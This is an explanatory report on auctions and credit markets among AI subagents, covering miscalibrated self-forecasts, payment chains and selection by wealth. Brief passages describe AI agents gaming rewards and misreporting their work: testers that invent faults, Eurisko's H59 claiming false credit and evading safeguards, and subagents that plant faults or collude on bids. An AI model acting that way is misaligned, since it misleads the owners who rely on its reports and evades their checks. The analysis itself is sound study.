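In the single-hour example, the tester valued the hour at 12 credits. Suppose it did so because it would earn 15 credits for finding a fault and believed it had an 80 per cent chance of finding one. If its real chance is 40 per cent, the hour is worth only 6 credits to it. The second-price rule removes the reward for lying but doesn't correct honest mistakes, so the tester still bids 12. It wins, pays the searcher's bid of 8 and loses 2 credits on average. The searcher, which would have done 8 credits' worth of work, doesn't get the hour.

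### How well models predict their own results

Fradkin and Krishnan measured this kind of error in MarketBench. They gave six models 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in open-source Python programs. Each model read the problem, then stated its chance of solving it in one attempt and the number of tokens it would need. The researchers compared these forecasts with actual attempts:

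| Model | Stated chance of success | Tasks solved | Tokens expected | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

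The models were almost equally good at the work, but their confidence differed by more than 31 percentage points. Only the two Claude models predicted their own success better than a simple rule that assigns the average success rate to every task.

The question described the problem and the test commands but not the tools. In the actual attempts, the models could run tests and revise their work. A model that expected to write a single untested answer would reasonably have predicted less success and fewer tokens. This may explain part of the GPT models' caution, but it can't explain Gemini's overconfidence.

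Models also predict their token use badly when they can investigate the task first. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), eight models could inspect the code and run preliminary commands before estimating their token use on 500 tasks. The correlation between estimates and actual use never exceeded 0.39 (1 would be perfect), and all eight models tended to underestimate. Claude Sonnet 4 spent more than twice the cost of the task on the estimate, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6 per cent. A trial run gives better predictions. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 after a single run of the task, but by then the owner has already paid for an attempt.

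### From a wrong forecast to a wrong bid

Suppose a subagent receives a payment b if it succeeds and pays a penalty F if it fails. Its compute costs c either way, and its chance of success is p. Its average profit is pb − c − (1 − p)F, so it breaks even when

b = [c + F(1 − p)] / p

Fradkin and Krishnan used this formula to calculate every bid from the model's own forecasts and a $2 penalty. Each model bid alone against a reserve price, which is the most the buyer would pay. The simulation drew the reserve price at random between $0 and $1, and the model won if its bid was lower.

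With compute at $0.05, the stated chance of success has a large effect on the bid:

| Stated chance of success | Break-even bid | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 93%, about Gemini's average | $0.20 | 80% |
| 80.6%, the rate that Gemini and GPT-5.2 both achieved | $0.54 | 46% |
| 63%, about GPT-5.2's average | $1.25 | 0% |

In the full simulation, Gemini won 84.6 per cent of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4 per cent, although they solved the same share of tasks. GPT-5.2 probably won those few auctions because its confidence varied from task to task. It earned $0.006 per task but could have earned $0.385 if it had known exactly which tasks it would solve.

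At the true success rate, a job that pays less than $0.54 loses money on average. A bidder as confident as Gemini accepts some of these jobs, while a bidder as cautious as GPT-5.2 refuses every job that pays $1 or less, including the profitable ones.

The size of the penalty determines whether errors about confidence or errors about token use matter more. The expected penalty is $0.14 at 93 per cent confidence and $0.74 at 63 per cent, far more than the compute costs. Without a penalty, the two bids would be about $0.05 and $0.08, and errors about token use would matter more. Gemini used 31 times as many tokens as it predicted, and Claude Opus used 2.4 times as many.

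### Why auctions favour overconfidence

When several subagents compete for a job, the lowest bid may come from the most capable one, the one with the lowest costs or the one that overestimates itself the most. Suppose six subagents have the same costs and the same 70 per cent chance of success. Each estimates its chance with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The subagent with the highest estimate wins, and its estimate averages about 83 per cent, compared with about 76 per cent when there are only two bidders. An owner who adds bidders therefore gets less reliable forecasts from the winners.

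When a subagent wins because it overestimates its own ability, the result resembles the winner's curse. Economists define the curse for auctions of something worth the same to every bidder, such as an oil field of unknown size. The bidder with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is probably too high. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) tested GPT-4o in such auctions. When winners paid their own bids, they lost money on average at every group size tested.

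A subagent's chance of success depends partly on its own ability, which makes the problem easier to correct. If the subagents' abilities and errors are unrelated, a well-calibrated bidder doesn't need to adjust its forecast when it wins. But if they are all estimating the difficulty of the same task, even a well-calibrated bidder should lower its forecast after winning, because the others thought the task was harder.

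Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of correcting bids in Agora, their auction without payments. They ran the auction with the models' raw confidence, then with confidence adjusted to match past accuracy:

| Test | Best single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, adjusted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (questions in many subjects) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
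| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

When subagents bid their raw confidence, the auction did worse than a single model working alone on four of the five tests. Zhou and colleagues call this the winner's curse. The AIME result means little because that test has only 30 problems. But raw bids helped on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, where the auction scored 51.4 and a single model scored 44.1. Adjusting the bids raised the auction's score to 54.3.

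### Harder tasks and newer models

The models in MarketBench were too cautious on average, but on harder work models are usually overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require larger changes to programs. After reading the finished solutions, GPT-5.2-Codex gave them an average 73 per cent chance of being correct, but 35 per cent were. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61 per cent, and the actual figure was 27 per cent. Before starting, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99 per cent on average, then solved 22 per cent of the tasks.

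Claude, GPT and Gemini could barely tell in advance which tasks they would solve. In pairs of one task that a model solved and one that it failed, Claude had forecast a higher chance of success for the solved task 64 per cent of the time, GPT 62 per cent and Gemini 53 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

A newer study, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), found the same bias in models doing tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, chosen as one of the strongest open models, overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. The study included no closed models, so the leading ones of late 2026 may predict their own success better.

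One of their tasks shows how this could lead an auction to pick the wrong model. GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88 per cent. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. If Qwen's compute is cheaper, Qwen makes the lower break-even bid and wins the job every time.

### Showing models their own record

Fradkin and Krishnan tried giving each model a short summary of its results on the other tasks, with its success rate, its average stated confidence and how far it had underestimated its token use. When there were enough tasks from the same program, the summary also included the model's record on those.

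Forecasts improved. The average stated chance of success rose from 73 to 81 per cent, closer to the actual success rate of 79 per cent. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and result (lower is better), fell from 0.184 to 0.169. But stating 79 per cent for every task would have scored slightly better, at about 0.166.

The auction results hardly changed. Average profit went from $0.085 to $0.082 per task, and the shortfall from perfect knowledge narrowed only from $0.24 to $0.23. A model can learn from its record how good it is in general, but not which tasks it will fail. If every subagent gives itself an 80 per cent chance of success on every task and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the auction can only pick the cheapest subagent.

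In a live market with 50 tasks, adding such a record raised the number solved from 23 to 28. An earlier run of the same market without the record had solved 29, so the improvement may be due to chance. Fradkin and Krishnan blame the run that solved 23 mainly on Gemini, which bid aggressively, won often and performed poorly.

Records can also mislead when the tasks or tools change. Judging by its record on the MarketBench tasks, GPT-5.2 should be more confident, but that would probably be a mistake on tasks as hard as those Kaddour and colleagues used. GPT-5.2 also solved 37 of the 50 tasks when it could run tests and revise its work, but 24 in the plainer set-up of the live market.

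### Paying by result

Paying subagents only when they succeed can still lead them to overstate their chances. In *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013) showed this for a simple scheme in which the task goes to the agent that claims the highest chance of success, and that agent earns a fixed reward if it succeeds. If attempting the task costs nothing, every agent will claim to be certain of success.

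Their solution also charges for failure. In their example, a finished task is worth 210, and three agents could attempt it:

| Agent | Cost | Chance of success | Expected value (210 × chance − cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50% | 75 |
| B | 100 | 100% | 110 |
| C | 60 | 90% | 129 |

C wins because it offers the highest expected value. Without C, the best available value would be B's 110. C therefore receives 210 − 110 = 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails. After its own costs, it makes 19 on average, which is how much more expected value it offers than B. An agent that exaggerated to win would lose money on average, so agents do best by bidding honestly.

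The rule assumes that each agent knows its own chance of success. Suppose A mistakenly believes its chance is 95 per cent. It then states a value of 169.5 and beats C. It receives 81 if it succeeds and pays 129 if it fails. It expects to make 40.5 but loses 54 on average. Choosing A instead of C reduces the total value by the same amount.

In an open market, this mistake would not hurt the buyer, who ends up with 129 whether A succeeds or fails. A single owner is not protected in this way, because when A fails, the owner gets back 129 of its own credits and has no finished task. The penalties help only if they change later decisions, for example by leaving A with too few credits to bid. They also require a reliable test of success and a balance large enough to pay them.

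### Outside assessors

In *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014), Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues criticised the assumption that agents can measure their own reliability. Their mechanism combines each agent's report with other agents' experience of its work, but finding the best allocation then takes much more computation. Their program needed up to a minute for 6 tasks and 50 agents, and hours for 8 tasks and 70 agents.

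Agents must also have no reason to distort their opinions of one another. *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty* (Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings, 2015) proved that paying agents by result keeps them honest only if the estimate that combines their opinions is linear in each opinion when the others stay fixed. A weighted average meets this condition, but taking the lowest opinion does not.

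Other language models may make poor assessors because they share the bidder's mistakes. In 87 per cent of cases, the three models Kaddour and colleagues tested agreed before work began on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. Telling reviewers to look for bugs in finished work reduced their overconfidence but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. The instruction lowered GPT's confidence about equally for good and bad work, so a simple numerical correction did better. Because these reviews require finished work, they also can't help decide which subagent should do it.

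An assessor can judge a plan before the work begins. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents submit plans as bids, and a jury of all the agents scores them. Results got worse with a smaller jury. They also got worse when agents could not score their own plans, so self-assessment still helped.

A statistical correction takes less compute to run but needs many past answers already marked right or wrong. Agora's correction was trained on public tests, including competitive programming. It raised the score on scientific programming only 0.2 points above the best single model, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between those tests and this task. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest scoring each bid partly on the bidder's track record, much as advertising auctions use predicted relevance.

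Owners who run their own models can also estimate a model's confidence from its internal activity. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared this method with one that uses the probabilities of the words a coding model produced. On database tasks, the internal method ranked a success above a failure 84 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent for word probabilities. Owners can't use the internal method on closed models that they reach only through a provider.

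### Learning to bid

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that seeing their own results was enough to make several models less overconfident, though none became fully accurate at judging their ability.

Training can improve a subagent's self-assessment further. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched its results. In a text-based game, the model learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, without getting worse at the tasks. It did not learn to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail, but a bidder mainly needs to compare tasks. The method requires access to the model's weights and enough successes and failures to learn from. On a simulated shopping site, the model succeeded so rarely that the results were inconclusive.

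Developers could also skip the forecast and reward a subagent directly for profitable bids, but the subagent would still need feedback from many completed jobs.

### Honest reports of known preferences

Other research suggests that language models are well suited to formal markets. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studies mechanisms that pair participants, such as students and schools, without using prices. In one such mechanism, deferred acceptance, each student submits a ranked list and applies to the first school on it. Each school provisionally keeps its preferred applicant, and rejected students move down their lists. Students can never gain by submitting a false ranking, but many people submit one anyway.

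The models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were honest more often than people:

| Mechanism | Is honesty always the best strategy? | Honest people | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | about 55% | 95% |
| A more efficient variant of it | No | about 70% | 87% |
| Choosing in random order | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |

The comparison between people and models is looser for random order, because they received different instructions. Under the "Boston" mechanism, where a false ranking can get a participant a better match, the models often submitted one and benefited, so their honesty elsewhere was not just habit. They also made mistakes in top trading cycles, a more complicated mechanism that rewards honesty, where Gemini was mostly honest only 70 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT was less honest when the instructions described a job market instead of schools or nurseries.

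These results are compatible with MarketBench because a model can faithfully report what it knows and still be wrong about what it can do. Here, the researchers gave every agent its complete list of preferences, so an honest agent only had to copy the list. In MarketBench, the models had to estimate their own chances of success. A program then calculated the bids, so poor bidding strategy can't explain MarketBench's results.

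Models may also do well with deferred acceptance because so much has been written about it. Hoshino and colleagues saw models name mechanisms and their best strategies, although the instructions did not. Models would not have this advantage in an auction its owner invented.

An owner could ask subagents only for facts they can check, such as which processor already holds their files, and use past results to estimate each subagent's chance of success. With a good enough record for each kind of task, the owner could also assign the work without taking bids.

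## Payments passed back along a chain of subagents

Paying by result is simple when one subagent does the whole task, but many tasks pass through several subagents, and the owner can judge only the finished product. Suppose the searcher finds a faster method for a program, the tester checks it, and the drafter writes notes for users. The owner pays 1 credit for the complete package. If the drafter keeps that credit because it worked last, the searcher and the tester earn nothing for work the package needed.

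One solution is for each subagent to sell the unfinished task to the next one in the chain, from the searcher to the tester to the drafter. Each buyer bases its bid on what it expects from the next sale, so part of the final credit should reach the searcher. Whether it does depends on the auction rule and the number of buyers at each step.

### Holland's bucket brigade

The computer scientist John Holland introduced such payments in the 1980s, in programs made of many simple if-then rules. Holland (2006), in *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, compares the problem of crediting early steps to chess, where a player learns who won but not which early moves made the win possible. In his scheme, each rule has a strength, which it spends like cash. The rules that fit the current situation bid according to their strength, and the highest bidders act and pay their bids to the rules that set up the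 situation. A rule gains strength only if later rules pay it more than it paid. Holland called this the bucket brigade, after lines of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. Rules pay only their neighbours in the chain, so the program never has to trace a result back through the whole chain.

Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, analysed a simple version. If a rule has strength S and the next one has strength S′, each use of the rule changes its strength to

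new S = S − bS + bS′

where b is the fraction of its strength that a rule bids. For the last rule, S′ is the final reward. The strength stops changing when S equals S′, so with a steady reward every rule in a chain ends up equally strong. That includes a rule that contributes nothing, as long as it always has a place in the chain, like the middleman who resold the half-repaired program unchanged.

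The reward also takes time to travel back. If b is 0.1 and all strengths start near zero, the last rule reaches half its final strength after 7 runs. The first rule in a chain of three needs 27 runs, and the first in a chain of ten needs 97. Wilson (1987), in *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System*, warned that long sequences might not get enough reinforcement, and proposed arranging rules in a hierarchy that keeps each chain short. In their patent *Method of controlling a classifier system*, Holland and Burks describe a system that creates extra rules to carry payments back to the early steps faster.

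Payments can also reward the wrong rule. In one of Grefenstette's examples, a rule earned 1,000 in one situation and nothing in another. Because it had a single strength for both situations, it passed back a large payment in both cases. A rule that led to the worthless situation reached a strength of 644, while a rule that reliably earned 300 stayed at 300, so the system chose the worthless path more often. Its average reward was 526 out of a possible 650, compared with 628 when every rule that took part in a run received a share of the final reward.

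A drafter would cause the same problem if it paid as much for broken programs as for working ones. Newer designs avoid this by letting bids depend on the state of the task, provided the bidder can recognise a broken program.

*Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* criticises Holland's scheme because it could create money from nothing. According to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025), Schmidhuber later let agents set their own bids and required total credit to stay constant, and Baum then added strict property rights. *Economy of Minds* (2026) uses bucket-brigade payments among language-model agents with fixed bids.

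### Why the second-price version needs clones

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, knew of no proof that any of the earlier schemes led self-interested agents to the best overall result. They supplied one for second-price auctions. At each step, the winner's profit is

reward for this step + highest bid at the next step − second-highest bid at this step

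Suppose each of the three steps in the example costs 0.10 credits, counted as a negative reward. The drafter receives 1 credit at the end, so the tested program is worth 0.90 to it. Under the second-price rule, no other bid would earn it more, so it bids 0.90. The tester can then expect 0.90 for its work, so it bids 0.80 for the new method. The searcher can in turn expect 0.80, so it bids 0.70 for the original task.

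In general, an honest bid equals the total future reward if the bidder acts now and the best agents act afterwards, so the highest bidder is always the agent that would act under an ideal central plan. Chang and colleagues proved that honest bidding is an equilibrium among agents that consider only the profit from one purchase and resale.

The seller receives the highest bid, but the buyer pays only the second-highest. If the drafter's rival bids 0.88, the drafter can bid 50 and still pay 0.88, while the tester receives 50. The tester would then be willing to pay far too much for the searcher's work. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

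Their remedy is to give every agent an exact clone. If two identical drafters both bid 0.90, the buyer pays what the seller receives. Clones also make overbidding risky. Without them, an agent that values a task at 1 can bid 100 and win it for nothing, because a better agent that values it at 2 has no reason to outbid 100. If the first agent has a clone that bids nearly as high, the winner pays far more than the task is worth.

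Chang and colleagues tested three payment rules on a line of positions, where agents had to move right five times to earn a reward of 0.8. The first was the second-price rule just described. In the second, a first-price auction, the buyer paid the seller the winning bid. In the third, called credit-conserving, the buyer paid the seller the second-highest bid. Without clones, agents did not find the best policy under any of the rules. Bids fell almost to zero under the first-price and credit-conserving rules, and bubbles formed under the second-price rule, so the agent for moving left outbid the agent for moving right. With clones, agents learned fastest under the credit-conserving rule.

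The lack of a rival bidder can also misdirect work without stopping it. In another test, the best plan alternated between two states and earned 0.5 on every move. Only one agent had any use for the second state, so its price was zero under the credit-conserving rule. The agent that could move the system into that state therefore bid only the 0.5 it would earn directly. Another agent could keep the system in the first state, earn 0.3 and sell the state back to itself for 0.5, so it bid 0.8 and won every time. As a result, the system earned 0.3 per move instead of 0.5.

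### One buyer at each step

Competition from clones leaves a subagent no profit, so Gemp and colleagues replaced the clones with competitors that differ in cost and skill. A single owner can still require clones to bid, but a subagent that only breaks even on average will eventually empty its account in a streak of bad luck. The owner would have to top up balances occasionally.

In the three-step chain, only the drafter can use a tested program, so it faces no competition and bids almost nothing in a first-price auction. Economists call a market with only one possible buyer a monopsony. The tester has used 0.10 credits' worth of compute and receives almost nothing, so it stops buying methods from the searcher, which loses its only customer. The package would have been worth 0.70 credits more than it cost to produce, but no subagent will start work on it.

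Now add a rival at each step that does the same work at a cost of 0.12. The rival drafter can pay up to 0.88 for the tested program, so the original drafter has to match that. The tester receives 0.88 and competes with a rival that can pay 0.76, and the searcher receives 0.76. If the subagents know each other's costs and the cheaper one wins ties, the payments are:

| Auction | One buyer: searcher and tester receive | Subsidy | With rivals: searcher and tester receive | Subsidy |
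|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.76 and 0.88 | 0 |
| Credit-conserving | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.76 and 0.88 | 0 |
| Second-price | 0.80 and 0.90 | 1.70 | 0.80 and 0.90 | 0.04 |

When the subagents have rivals, each of the three original subagents makes a profit of 0.02 under every rule. With only one buyer, only the second-price rule keeps the chain running, and the owner has to add 1.70 credits to a job that pays 1. A platform that pays in real money could not afford this. A single owner can issue the credits, but the drafter would then collect 0.90 per job for being the only buyer, and the steady flow of new credits would push up prices elsewhere.

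A long chain may fail even when every step has two capable bidders, because each buyer keeps a margin of 0.02 and these margins reduce what the first subagent receives. Nine such steps cost 0.90 in total, so the job is worth doing. But the price after the first step is only 0.04, while that step costs 0.10, so the chain fails under the first-price and credit-conserving rules. With exact clones, the price after the first step would be 0.20 and the chain would work.

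### Translators with one, two and four competitors

Gemp and colleagues tested this kind of collapse in a simulated translation market. Each agent translated between one pair of languages, and a finished translation earned $1. Translating directly from French to English cost $0.50, while going through Spanish cost $0.02. Together, the agents had to find the cheapest route from French to Korean, which went through Spanish and English and cost $0.04 in total.

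With one agent for each pair, first-price and credit-conserving auctions collapsed. The agents that translated into Spanish had only one possible buyer, so they received almost nothing and went bankrupt. Each bankruptcy removed a bidder from an earlier step, which could leave only one buyer there too, so the failure spread back through the network. The second-price rule avoided the collapse only with large subsidies, such as $0.88 for one sale of a Spanish text.

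Some steps behaved like monopsonies even though they had two bidders. For example, two agents could translate from German, but only one led towards the language a given customer wanted. An owner checking its market for competition should therefore count the bidders that can use each particular task.

The researchers then added competitors whose costs were up to 50% above or below the usual level. With two agents for each language pair, first-price auctions worked under two of the four bidding methods tested, and the market found the $0.04 route without subsidies. Agents using the other two methods learned badly. Those using Thompson sampling bid at random around their estimate of the winning bid. Even with a perfect estimate, they lost half of their auctions, often to worse competitors, and this broke the chain. Those using the other method, called Bayes-optimal, bid slightly below their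 estimate to make more profit. They predicted their losses correctly, so each loss made them more certain of their estimate without showing them how much higher they needed to bid. With four competitors, all the methods worked.

Gemp and colleagues chose first-price auctions for their later experiments because second-price auctions could need unlimited subsidies, and the credit-conserving versions of those often passed too little money back when competitors differed.

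### A trained market against a central agent

The next experiments used real language models. In the News Market, agents answered questions about invented corporate scandals, so no model could know the answers from training. Each of four kinds of publisher had its own documents and two competing agents that searched them, and a sales agent wrote the final answer. Small neural networks learned how much to bid, while the language models did not change. A similar experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. Ten agents each held one paragraph, and three others could answer.

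For comparison, a single central agent searched the same sources by alternating between reasoning and search requests. All the market's agents used the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Costs are in US cents per task and include all model calls:

| System | News Market: solved | Cost | HotpotQA: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.4% | 0.035 | 84.8% | 0.042 |
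| Market with mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.102 | 85.0% | 0.344 |
| Market with PPO | 40.0% | 0.053 | 58.0% | 0.292 |
| Central agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 1.060 | 91.2% | 1.677 |

On the News Market, the better market closed 82 per cent of the gap between the small and large models, at about a tenth of the large model's cost. On HotpotQA, it did no better than the central agent using the same model and cost eight times as much.

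Most of that extra cost came from an assessor, a language model that reads the task and the information gathered so far, then rates each agent's usefulness from 0 to 10. The agents' own work on HotpotQA cost 0.019 cents per task. In the News Market, the assessor is instructed to rate the sales agent 0 or 1 until the facts have been gathered, and to rate publishers highly if they hold missing facts. The bidding networks mainly learn what each rating is worth.

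The assessor therefore does much of an orchestrator's job. The market had also learned from many earlier tasks, while the central agent worked from instructions alone. The 25-point gain on the News Market could come from the ratings or the training as much as from the auctions. Giving the same ratings to an orchestrator that always picks the top-rated agent would help separate these effects.

A test on Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, comes closer to a direct comparison. Agents bid to produce, check or improve a solution, and a submitter could end the work by outbidding them. The auction solved 74.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.6 per cent for a prompted orchestrator and 69.2 per cent for a single attempt. It averaged 0.28 rounds of improvement per problem, compared with 0.24 for the orchestrator. The gain over the orchestrator was statistically significant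 but small, and this auction also relied on a trained value estimator and an assessor.

### Why one method bid too low

The two market rows in the table differ only in how the agents learned to bid, but the gap between them is larger than the gap between the two central agents. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method of learning from rewards, performed well at first in the News Market but got worse as competition grew.

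PPO scored each bid by comparing its profit with a running average of past profits. Early in training, bids were low and winners made large profits, so the average was high. Suppose the average is 0.10 credits when rivals start to bid more. If the agent raises its bid and still loses, it earns nothing, which is 0.10 below average. If the higher bid wins, the profit may be only 0.04, which is 0.06 below average. In both cases PPO makes higher bids less likely, so the agent bids too low after its rivals have raised their bids.

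The average fell more slowly than profits. Each new result moved it 1 per cent of the way towards that result, so closing half the gap to a new level of profit took about 69 results.

Gemp and colleagues used mirror descent, which avoids this comparison by estimating the task's value separately. The agent then bids a smaller share of that value after a win and a larger share after a loss, so a loss always pushes the bid up towards the estimate, regardless of what the agent earned before.

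### How much work first-price auctions misplace

Even with several buyers, a first-price auction can lose value. Some subagents bid further below what a task is worth to them than others do, so the task may not go to the subagent that values it most.

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with several of the same authors, studies how large such losses can get. The price of anarchy compares the best possible value with the value achieved when bidders act strategically. Earlier researchers had proved that a first-price auction in equilibrium achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value. If the bidders' values are independent, the minimum rises to 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5 per cent.

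Trivedi and colleagues proved a better guarantee for markets with close competitors. Suppose at least two bidders always value the task at a fraction α or more of the average top value. Competition between them keeps the winning bid at or above that level, and the auction also captures at least 63 per cent of the value above it. Together these guarantee a share of

(1 − 1/e) + α/e

If α is one half, the guarantee is about 82 per cent. It is weaker when competition is sometimes absent. If the bidders reach 90 per cent of the average top value on only nine tasks in ten, the guarantee is no more than the original 63 per cent with two such bidders, about 74 per cent with four, and about 84 per cent with sixteen.

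Actual losses in simulated auctions were much smaller. The researchers used the records of 110 models on more than 30,000 test questions, and let each model bid strategically below its expected accuracy minus its cost. The auction achieved 99.2 per cent of the best possible value. It still achieved 98.8 per cent when they searched for the most harmful bids that lowered each bidder's profit only slightly. Sending each type of question to the model with the best record on that type achieved 89.4 per cent.

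Weak competition caused the largest losses in a comparison of four small groups. When one strong model faced three weak ones, the winner bid an average of 29 per cent below its value, and the market lost 5.1 per cent of the possible value. A group with two strong models and two weak ones lost 0.8 per cent.

These simulations gave each bidder a good estimate of its own value, so they leave out errors from subagents misjudging their ability. They also cover only single sales, where a low price doesn't harm the finished work as long as the right bidder wins. The drafter that buys a tested program for nothing would score 100 per cent on this measure, because the only possible buyer won, but in a chain that price bankrupts the tester. An owner should therefore check what each sale pays the seller as well as who wins it.

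Trivedi and colleagues suggest that a platform enter its own model as a bidder and announce the bid in advance, which sets a minimum price. In the three-step example, suppose the owner has a spare drafter whose work would cost 0.30. The owner can then bid 0.70 for the tested program, so the regular drafter has to pay at least that much and the tester covers its costs. The owner needs such a backup at every step with only one buyer, because otherwise the tester, for example, would pay the searcher nothing.

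### Parallel work and bidders that plan ahead

In both Chang and colleagues' theory and Gemp and colleagues' market, one agent at a time owns the whole unfinished task. In many programming jobs, though, subagents can work at the same time. The drafter could write notes while the tester runs tests, and a third subagent could combine the results. The chain has no rule for dividing the final reward between two pieces of work that are useful only together. An owner could make the subagents work one after another, but would lose the time that parallel work saves.

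Subagents also have to be short-sighted. Chang and colleagues' agents maximise the profit from each sale separately, and Gemp and colleagues trained theirs the same way. A subagent that planned several steps ahead might leave a small fault in its work so it could buy the task back later and earn credits for the repair. Two subagents might agree to keep their bids low at a step where they are the only buyers, which would bring back the monopsony. Gemp and colleagues leave malicious bidding and collusion to future work.

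## Selecting subagents by wealth

Paying the wrong subagent matters much more when credits determine which subagents survive. Some systems remove subagents that run out of credits and copy the rich ones, which is meant to improve the population from job to job. This fails when credits don't reflect contribution, because each round of selection then copies subagents that are good at collecting credits and removes some that are good at the work.

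Suppose five testers earn 1 credit for every fault they report. Four of them find one real fault per job. The fifth finds none but reports two that don't exist, and the owner's check misses this. After each job, the owner deletes one of the testers that earned least and replaces it with a copy of the one that earned most. After four jobs, all five testers invent faults. The owner now pays 10 credits per job instead of 6, so the testers look more productive, but they no longer find real faults.

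Without selection, the same mistake would have wasted 2 credits per job and left four useful testers at work. Selection also does more lasting damage than starvation, because a starved subagent can resume work once it receives credits, but the owner can restore a deleted one only from a saved copy of its instructions.

### Parasites in early learning programs

In Holland's rule-based systems, several rules could be active when the final reward arrived, and they usually shared it. Baum and Durdanovic's *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000) points out that a rule could therefore profit just by being active at that moment, even if its action made the result worse.

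Suppose three useful rules each pay 3.5 credits to take part and split a reward of 12 equally, so each makes half a credit. If a fourth rule joins at the end, pays 1 credit and does nothing, every share falls from 4 to 3. The fourth rule makes 2 credits per run, while the useful rules each lose half a credit and eventually drop out. Baum and Durdanovic describe this as a tragedy of the commons and note that such systems rarely kept chains of more than a few rules stable.

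A parasite can also appear in a system with no market. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for new ideas in areas such as mathematics, chip design and a naval war game. It could also write new heuristics. Each concept had a record of its creator and a score of up to 1,000, called Worth. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the computer with a mind of its own*, the Worth of a weapon that did badly in the war game fell from 500 to 100.

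H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat writes in *EURISKO* (1983) that he could not at first see what made it so good. He then found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. An entry on Eurisko at LessWrong, an online forum, adds that such false credit made the program use the heuristic more often.

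Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small part of the code that they could not modify. In an internal market, the account balances and the record of which subagent did what need the same protection.

### Baum's two rules

In the 1990s Eric Baum built a market of small programs, called Hayek after the economist Friedrich Hayek. He aimed for a market that a new agent could enter only if it was more useful than its direct competitors (*Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, 1996). Baum and Durdanovic later attributed the failures of Holland's systems and Eurisko to the lack of two rules, which Miller and Drexler had also discussed.

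**Credits must be conserved.** Every credit an agent pays goes to another agent, as in Spawn's tree of managers. New credits come only from rewards for the task.

**Everything must have an owner.** Only the owner can act on its property, sell it or collect the reward, and the owner can refuse to sell.

Hayek met the second rule by auctioning the whole task to one agent at a time. Each agent simulated its own program on the current state, estimated the value of the result, and bid that amount or its whole balance, whichever was smaller. The highest bidder bought the task from its previous owner and made its changes. An owner that outbid everyone else kept the task at no cost, because it paid itself.

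Payments between agents cancel out, so together the agents can gain only what the task pays them, less the first bid and a small tax. If every agent also refuses deals that lose it credits, a newcomer can profit only by raising the total that the task pays. Agents that accept losing deals go broke. The middleman that resold a half-repaired program unchanged would lose credits if the drafter already bid 12 for the program, because it would have to pay the tester more than 12 to win it and could resell it for only 12.

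The first rule also covered reproduction. An agent with more than ten times the standard starting capital created a mutated copy of itself, gave the copy the standard amount from its own balance, and usually took about a tenth of the copy's profits. Hayek removed any agent whose balance fell below its starting capital and returned the remainder to its creator, so the creator bore the losses of its bad copies.

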